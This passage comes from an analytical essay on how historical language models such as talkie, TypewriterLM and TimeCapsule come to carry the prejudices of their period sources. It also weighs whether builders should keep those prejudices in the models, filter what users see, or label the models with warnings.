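| TypewriterLM, large set | 287,860 answers from passages dated before 1913 | Rejected weak pairs; the historical model wrote the questions |
| talkie | Etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works, then talkie's own replies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged replies; Claude Opus 4.6 chatted with talkie |
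| Ranke-4B | Texts from before the cutoff | Göttlich and colleagues describe none |

In TypewriterLM's tuning data, an answer may contain only words from its source passage, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". A program rejects answers that contain any other words, but allows small changes such as different word endings. This keeps modern vocabulary out, but an answer can still change the passage's meaning. For example, it could reorder "women are weaker than men" into "men are weaker than women".

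The selection of answers could matter more. If 20% of the candidate answers are hostile to some group, and the modern judge keeps a quarter of those and half of the others, the hostile share falls from 20% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 11%, even though every word is authentic. Luo and colleagues asked the judge about quality and coherence, not offensiveness, but a modern model might still rate a hostile answer as poor. Comparing the hostile share before and after selection would show whether it did.

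Levine and colleagues relied more on modern models to tune talkie. They first tuned it on questions and answers drawn from period manuals. They then used direct preference optimisation, in which a judge compares a model's replies and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Claude's average rating of talkie's replies for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between itself and Claude. They say that feedback from an AI system "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this training, for example, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the bulleted style of a modern web article. They hope to use historical models as judges in future.

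Göttlich and colleagues train and tune Ranke-4B only on text from before the cutoff, and they argue that this makes it reproduce the period's beliefs and moral judgements more reliably. Their article on the project gives no measurements to support the claim.

Tuning can greatly change what a model's answers reveal. Talkie's chat version recalled about twelve times as many events as its base version, although it may have learned some of the answers from encyclopedias in the tuning data. Tuning may also make prejudice easier to detect, because a base model that seems only mildly prejudiced when prompted for opinions might just be bad at answering questions.

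An opinion that appears after tuning may not have been there before. If an answer from talkie's chat version is critical of married women working, the criticism could come from the books and newspapers of its main training or from an etiquette manual of 1859. If the answer is supportive, the support could come from a progressive writer of the 1920s, Claude's preferences as a judge or Claude's side of the conversations. Researchers can't identify the source from the answer alone. talkie-lm's public collection *talkie 13b* includes both the base and chat versions, so they can measure how much the tuning changed a stereotype overall. To separate the effects of the manuals, the judge and the conversations, they would also need the versions from between those stages.

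TypewriterLM allows a cleaner comparison because Luo and colleagues tuned the same base model in two ways. Training once on the large set left the model's score for events before the cutoff almost unchanged (1.227 bits per byte, against 1.235 for the base model), while training 15 times on the small set raised it to 1.958. Yet the two tuned versions recalled events about equally well under the relaxed criterion (20.3% and 20.5%). Two chatbots from the same base can therefore seem equally knowledgeable while assigning very different probabilities to the same text. Applying a paired-sentence test to the base model and both tuned versions would show whether their prejudices also differ.

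### Changing one thing at a time

Model size is the choice that has come closest to a controlled test in a historical model. Kocur trained three Polish models of different sizes on the same text, for the same number of steps and with the same random seed. The two larger models named national, ethnic or religious groups about equally often, but Kocur read only the largest model's continuations for hostility. Kocur also trained only one model of each size, so the test can't separate the effect of size from chance.

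Modern models provide better evidence about cause and effect. *Pythia* (2023) presents the family of models that Yahia and colleagues later used to study bias. Its makers saved each model many times during training and recorded the order of the text, so they could return to an earlier point and repeat the rest of the training with one change. They did this for four models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of the training text. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried the last 21%.

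They then tested the models with a version of CrowS-Pairs revised to fix some of its faults, and with WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations in a stereotyped way. Stereotyping fell in all the models on both tests. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. A model that wrote "she" every time would score 50% on a balanced set of male and female occupations, so the swap seems to have done more than make "she" common. The models' general ability to predict words hardly changed.

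This experiment shows that the pronouns in a corpus can cause gender bias in a model, which the correlations in other studies can't establish. It gives some support to Grigorian and Yaghoobian's view that TimeCapsule's five-to-one ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns must affect the model. But the swap removed masculine pronouns entirely, a far more drastic change than any difference between two historical corpora. Even the last 7% of the training text was 21 billion tokens, more than TimeCapsule's entire training text. The experiment also changed only pronouns, so it provides no evidence about contempt for women or attitudes to race.

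Larger models had stronger gender bias on CrowS-Pairs before the swap, and the swap reduced their bias more. *Pythia* suggests that larger models learn the patterns in their text more thoroughly. If so, a bigger historical model could be more prejudiced than a small one trained on the same books, and its prejudices might match the books more closely. *Pythia* also cites three studies as evidence that models tend to exaggerate the biases in their training data, but those studies deal with images, so they don't show that a language model would exaggerate Victorian prejudices.

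The order of the training text may also affect a model's bias, according to a suggestion cited in *Pythia*. The swap in that experiment came only at the end of training, so the experiment can't show whether the same change would have had less effect at the start. Builders who train a model on documents in chronological order can't therefore assume that the order is harmless.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web pages, using the same model design and the same amount of computing. The twin is a much better comparison for talkie than BERT is for TimeCapsule. But web pages differ from old print in subject and scanning errors as well as date, so a difference in prejudice between the two models would still have several possible causes.

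### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have trained several historical models that differ in one choice and measured their prejudices. The Polish project makes this affordable, because its code and corpus are public and training the 107-million-parameter model cost about $24. Researchers could train four versions:

1. **Baseline:** a random 60% of the corpus.
2. **Sources:** the same amount of text, after dropping enough Austro-Hungarian print to make it equal to the print from the Russian Empire.
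3. **Cleaning:** the baseline documents with the deleted lines put back, which requires downloading the original scans' text again.
4. **Leakage:** the baseline with some documents replaced by the later ones that Kocur excluded.

All four should train for the same number of steps. Five copies of each, with different random seeds, would cost about $480 and take 28 days on one processor. Copies are needed because chance alone can change bias scores a great deal, as Yahia and colleagues found with ten copies of a Pythia model. If the variation they report is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, five copies per version would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 3 percentage points in an overall bias score. For a category as unstable as physical appearance, the difference would have to be about 13 points.

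The researchers would measure prejudice in each version's training text as well as in the models, then calculate

response = change in the model's score / change in the corpus's score

For example, suppose evening out the sources raises the share of hostile passages from 8% to 10% in the corpus and from 9% to 12% in the model's output. The response is the model's change divided by the corpus's change, 3 / 2 = 1.5, so the model has exaggerated the change. A response of 1 would mean that the model changed as much as the corpus. The ratio is useful only when the corpus's score changes clearly, so the individual scores need to be published too.

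To study tuning, the researchers could tune each of the five baseline copies twice, once on a random set of period answers and once on a set of the same size chosen by a modern judge. Any consistent difference in prejudice would then come from the judge's choices.

All the models need to be tested on the same held-out documents, drawn at random from every source. Many training programs instead hold out the last 1% of the files in alphabetical order. Kocur calculates that this would have held out all 2,714 literary transcriptions in the Polish corpus, making them 74% of the test text although they are less than 1% of the corpus. A model could then appear to have lost the newspapers' prejudices only because the test consisted mostly of novels and poems.

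Reading the models' output would take more work than training them. At Kocur's rate of about 320 flagged continuations per model, the 20 models would produce roughly 6,400 passages for historians to judge. Researchers could start with paired sentences written for the period, which a program can score in minutes, and then have historians read passages only for the choices that seem to affect prejudice.

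## Should a historical model's prejudices be kept, filtered or labelled?

Nobody seems to have measured how closely a historical model's prejudices match those in its sources, but builders still have to decide what to do about the model's prejudices. They can leave them in, train the model to avoid expressing them, filter what users see, or publish the model with a warning. They can also combine some of these options, for example by leaving the prejudices in the model and filtering only the replies of a public chatbot.

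### Keeping the prejudices for research

Grigorian and Yaghoobian want TimeCapsule's prejudices left in. Companies usually train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which teaches the chatbots to avoid offending people. A Victorian model trained this way might refuse to write anything racist or imperialist, which would make it of little use to historians of racism and empire. Grigorian and Yaghoobian add that to fix the bias "would be to falsify the historical record".

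The practical argument is stronger than the one about falsification. A historian who wants to see how a colonial official might have defended a policy learns nothing from a refusal. Retraining TimeCapsule, however, wouldn't change the parliamentary papers it was trained on. It would falsify the record only for people who treat the model as the record, and Grigorian and Yaghoobian themselves warn that the model is not "a proxy for Victorian consciousness". They see such models as specialised instruments for scholars and artists, and don't suggest offering them widely as chatbots.

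Kocur takes a similar view of the Polish models but pays more attention to who will use them. Antisemitic output is evidence that the models learned from the period's print without anyone sanitising it, and suppressing it would make them less valuable to historians. It is also a hazard. Researchers who download a model with its documentation know what to expect, while someone chatting with it on a website might meet an antisemitic sentence without having asked for one. (Kocur's hand reading implies that about 1.2% of continuations of neutral prompts are prejudiced against some national, ethnic or religious group.)

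Kocur therefore released the models with a content warning and terms of use, and advises against any public chat version without a filter and a visible explanation. Nothing in the software enforces this advice. The models are on a public website under a permissive licence, so anyone can download one and build a chatbot from it.

### Why talkie's builders released a chatbot

Levine and colleagues' stated reasons for building talkie have little to do with prejudice. Their page begins with the appeal of talking to someone from the past, but most of it is about AI research. They want to know whether a model can predict events after its cutoff, come up with later inventions such as the helicopter, or learn to program without having read about digital computers. They also want to find out which traits of modern models come from the web, the source of most of their training text.

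They chose the end of 1930 because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States. They used mainly English text because they are native speakers and could check it themselves. They call adding other languages a high priority, partly because it would bring in more diverse perspectives.

In July 2026, Polay, Farr and Jack, three doctoral students at Canadian universities, published *The Archive is Not a Toy*, a critique of the talkie project that draws partly on the team's interviews. They report that David Duvenaud told the podcast Hard Fork that the team wanted to make everything public, and that the 1930s were the latest date with "almost zero legal headaches". They also report that the team rejected the idea of training talkie to avoid bigoted answers because this would mean putting "their thumb on the scale".

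Polay and colleagues reply that the team had already influenced the result by choosing the sources. The tuning supports their point, since Claude judged talkie's replies and so brought modern preferences into the chat version. The team could have declined to add more modern influence, but it had already added some.

### Whose 1930?

Polay and colleagues argue that white, male and elite writers probably dominate talkie's corpus, and that digitisation narrows it further. They blame the team for relying on text that was easy to obtain. Five months before the release, Farr met Levine and Radford and asked what they would include and leave out, and how they would acknowledge the gaps. She had expected to discuss new ways of transcribing archives. According to the critique, the two showed only vague interest in her questions and considered them outside the project's scope.

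The critique also objects to how the website presents talkie's answers. In response to a question about whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, talkie generated a refusal and a statement that Black and white people should be kept apart. The site advertises talkie as "an LM from 1930", so a casual user might take this for the general opinion of the time. Another answer described women as intellectually inferior to men, which Polay and colleagues say was a view held largely by the white elite.

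They give no evidence for this last claim. A corpus written mostly by elite men doesn't show whether the people missing from it, such as farm workers and factory hands, were less prejudiced than its writers, equally prejudiced or more so. The objection is much stronger for the answer about the Black professor. Black Americans had their own universities and newspapers in 1930, so an answer that treats segregation as common sense leaves out people who had every reason to reject it.

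Polay and colleagues want the team to release its training data and to design future models with archivists and historians. They acknowledge that better sources would help only partly at present. Much of the past was never recorded in print, libraries haven't digitised everything that was, and most scanned handwriting has no transcription. Even a careful builder would therefore need to explain what is missing.

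### What talkie's filter does

After the release, the team added a filter that uses a second AI model, from the Qwen3Guard family, to check both the user's messages and talkie's replies. When the model flags a reply, the website covers it with a notice that the message is potentially inappropriate and a button labelled "Show it anyway".

FriendliAI's *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B*, a description of one model in the family, lists a category called "Unethical Acts" that includes discrimination, stereotypes, hate speech and insults. These present-day categories make sense for protecting present-day users, but a flag doesn't show whether an opinion was common in 1930 or who held it. The filter could also miss politely worded prejudice and flag old words that were once neutral.

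The filter doesn't alter talkie itself, so the team's objection to skewing the model doesn't apply, but it does change which answers users see. Suppose 20 of 100 answers about some group are hostile, and the filter hides 16 of those and 4 of the other 80. Only 4 of the 80 remaining answers are hostile, so the hostile share falls from 20% to 5%. Someone who never presses the button would get a much kinder picture of the period's print than the model produces. Someone who presses it every time would see all 100 answers, but might pay extra attention to the worst ones.

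Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that an answer is probably incomplete and at best a narrow view of the past. This warning is more informative than "inappropriate", but it should also appear on inoffensive answers. Talkie's advice on running a household comes from the same limited range of writers as its views on race, but a filter would have no reason to flag it.

They also point out that companies commonly train chatbots not to produce bigoted text. Training talkie this way would conflict with their aim of a fuller history. If talkie declined to answer the question about the Black professor, that would remove the segregationist's opinion without adding any Black person's, and 1930 might appear more tolerant than it was.

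### Does the corpus match the label?

Whether keeping a model's prejudices is honest depends on how the model is labelled. If talkie were labelled "trained on digitised English-language print from before 1931", keeping them would be honest as long as the model reproduced that print accurately. The label "An LM from 1930" implies that the model represents the period itself, so the model could mislead people about the period even if it matched its corpus perfectly.

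Grigorian and Yaghoobian acknowledge that TimeCapsule's corpus consists mainly of print from the centre of the British Empire and under-represents working-class people, colonised people and oral traditions. Yet they defend its five-to-one ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns as "a historically accurate property of the dataset". The ratio does describe the dataset accurately, but they chose the documents in it and could have defended the ratio from any other selection in the same way.

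Changing the sources therefore differs from censoring the model. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages on Indian self-government, nearly all by British officials, and 800 are dismissive. A builder then adds 250 passages from Indian-run newspapers, of which 25 are dismissive. The dismissive share falls from 80% to 825 / 1,250 = 66%, although the builder hasn't deleted or softened any of the original passages. Whether 66% better reflects what was printed in the period depends on how much each side published. Grigorian and Yaghoobian suggest adding colonial newspapers and pamphlets in future, which could weaken some of the prejudices they want to preserve.

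Yakura and colleagues propose a labelling standard under which researchers who use a historical model would report its corpus, size and cutoff, state what they do and don't claim it represents, and describe any check against evidence from the time. They call such a model "a generative extension of what was written and preserved". Talkie's builders name the kinds of text they used and some of the collections, but outsiders can't check how well the texts represent the period without a list of the documents.

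### Old categories in a modern news tool

A label matters most when people don't realise they are using a historical model. In *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025) studied a program that assigns topics to news stories. It was trained on New York Times articles from 1987–2007 and the topic labels that the newspaper's staff had given them. The researchers were using the program in their own work on current news when they noticed that one of its topic labels was "blacks".

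The label was on 22,332 articles, or 1.2% of the archive. To find out what the program had learned from them, the researchers ran it on four collections: 5,000 archive articles with the label, 5,000 without it, 437 articles published in April 2023 by news outlets serving Black communities, and 8,163 from national outlets in the same month. The program gives each article a score from 0 to 1 for each label, and the researchers counted a label as assigned when its score passed 0.2.

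They then took 20 articles that passed the threshold from each collection and made 1,000 slightly altered copies of each, to see which words changed the score. "Racial" and "racism" raised it, as did "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women". The researchers also read the 25 top-scoring articles in each collection. Articles with the label in the archive and articles from national outlets were largely about police, courts and discrimination. Articles from Black outlets covered a wider range of subjects, and the program's predictions for them were less certain. It had apparently learned to recognise how a mainstream newspaper used to write about Black Americans, rather than stories about Black Americans in general.

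Six recent articles, which the researchers picked by hand, show what can go wrong:

| Article | Score for "blacks" | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Asian discrimination during Covid-19, CNN | 0.04 | The program treated it as a health story |
| The same subject, Fox News | 0.35 | It contained the word "racism" |
| Black Lives Matter, three articles | 0.65–0.77 | They contained the word "Black" |
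| Black Lives Matter fundraising, Fox News | 0.02 | It mostly used the abbreviation "BLM" |

Six articles can show that such errors happen but not how often. In *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, a summary for the research project Media Cloud, Savage (2025) overstates the finding by writing that the program automatically flagged articles with words like "racial" or "minorities". Those words raised an article's score, but the study doesn't show that they always raised it past the threshold.

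The study matters for the debate about filters because the offensive word was a smaller problem than the misclassification. Changing the label to "Black Americans" would leave nothing for a filter to catch, but the Fox News story about anti-Asian discrimination would still get the wrong topic. Bhargava and colleagues don't recommend giving up such tools. They advise newsrooms to test the tools on current stories before adopting them and to find out what text the tools were trained on, although they doubt that companies will reveal this without collective pressure.

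The case also supports Grigorian and Yaghoobian's distinction between tools for studying the past and tools for everyday use, but that distinction is hard to maintain in practice. The archive's newest articles were less than twenty years old when the study appeared, and few people would consider a program trained on them historical.

### Twenty-two minutes with a model from 1930

Yakura and colleagues' experiment with talkie seems to be the only one so far on how a historical model affects its users' beliefs. It dealt with the "illusion of moral decline", the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert's term for people's tendency to think that earlier generations were kinder and more honest. Surveys repeated over many years show little sign of such a decline.

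The researchers recruited 240 adults in the United States and Britain and registered their plan in advance. The experiment had four stages:

1. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.
2. They learned which model they would use. A random 121 got talkie and the other 119 got GPT-5.5.
3. They asked the model a few questions, then predicted how it would judge four subjects, such as spanking a child or marriage between people of different races. They had up to three attempts at each, with feedback, and then chatted freely with the model.
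4. They gave the same ratings again.

Half of the participants finished within 22 minutes. For each one, the researchers calculated

perceived decline = rating of people today − rating of people 100 years ago

A negative score means that the participant thought people used to care more about being good.

| Measure | talkie, before → after | GPT-5.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 → 4.66 | 5.54 → 5.39 |
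| Rating of people 20 years ago | 5.62 → 5.24 | 5.65 → 5.45 |
| Perceived decline over 100 years | −0.80 → 0.07 | −0.61 → −0.54 |
| Share who thought people value being good less today than 100 years ago | 61.2% → 40.5% | 53.8% → 50.4% |

Talkie raised the perceived-decline score by 0.79 points more than GPT-5.5 did (95% interval 0.44 to 1.15), which removed the illusion on average. The change came from lower opinions of the past, since ratings of people today hardly moved. Participants who used talkie also agreed more strongly that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but they were not clearly more likely to agree that it had made them reconsider their own values.

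This study gives some support to keeping the prejudices in. Participants heard talkie's views on race, women and homosexuality, and mostly commented on how much attitudes had changed. But the evidence that they didn't absorb any prejudice is weak. The researchers asked about participants' values in general and didn't measure their attitudes to women or ethnic groups before and after. They also told everyone at the end that the study wasn't promoting historical views, and users of a public chatbot aren't told this.

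Critics of talkie have reason to worry about the same result. A short session lowered people's opinion of a whole generation by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and the experiment did not require talkie's answers to be typical of 1930. If talkie exaggerated the period's prejudices, it might have removed the illusion even more effectively. Participants' beliefs about moral decline would then have become more accurate because they had been misled about the past.

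The choice of topics probably contributed too. The questions were about contested issues, while the ratings were about kindness and honesty. Questions about helping neighbours or caring for elderly parents might have made 1930 look better. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the change may partly reflect the topics that came up.

Oddly, ratings of people 20 years ago also fell more after participants talked to talkie, although its training text contained nothing about the 2000s. Yakura and colleagues suggest that participants who lowered their rating for 1930 adjusted the rating between 1930 and the present to match. Some may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, because they were asked about the past again just after talking to a model of it.

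The two models differed in size and style as well as cutoff, so the experiment can't show that the cutoff caused the change. Talkie's modern twin would have been a closer comparison. Participants gave their second ratings straight after the conversation, so it is also unclear whether the effect lasts. People who became better at predicting talkie's answers didn't change their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.08), so it is unclear what persuaded people. A third group that read real newspaper articles from 1930 would show whether a chatbot has any effect beyond that of the documents.

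### What each side would need to show

Grigorian and Yaghoobian need an example of research that depends on an unfiltered model. Suppose TimeCapsule's output suggested a link between two ideas that historians had overlooked, and historians then confirmed it in documents outside the training data. If a version of the model trained to avoid offence gave no hint of the link, that would be a good reason to keep the prejudices in. Until someone finds such a case, a historian could reply that searching the original texts is safer, because each hostile sentence in them has an author and a date.

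Kocur's position depends on warnings having an effect, and Polay and colleagues' on casual users being misled without them. One experiment could test both by showing people talkie's answer about the Black professor with no notice, with the current "inappropriate" notice, or with a sentence describing whose writing the model learned from. Participants would then estimate what share of Americans, and of Black Americans, agreed with the answer in 1930. If individual guesses typically vary by about 25 percentage points, 100 people per group would usually be enough to detect a 10-point difference between two groups. If all three groups gave similar guesses, the wording of the label would matter less than either side supposes.

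Polay and colleagues would also need to show that a wider range of sources changes a chatbot's answers. It might not, because Black Americans were only about a tenth of the US population in 1930. A model trained on a perfectly representative sample of American opinion could still give a white person's answer about nine times in ten. Showing several answers, each from a differently described speaker, might reveal the period's disagreements better than adding sources to a chatbot that answers as one speaker, but only if the corpus contained enough text by each kind of speaker.

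Levine and colleagues would need to explain what their research gains from an unfiltered public chatbot. Their forecasting test uses the probabilities the model assigns to descriptions of later events, and hiding some of the chatbot's replies does not change those probabilities. Publishing a list of talkie's sources and how often the filter flags its answers on different subjects would let historians judge whether "from 1930" is a fair description.
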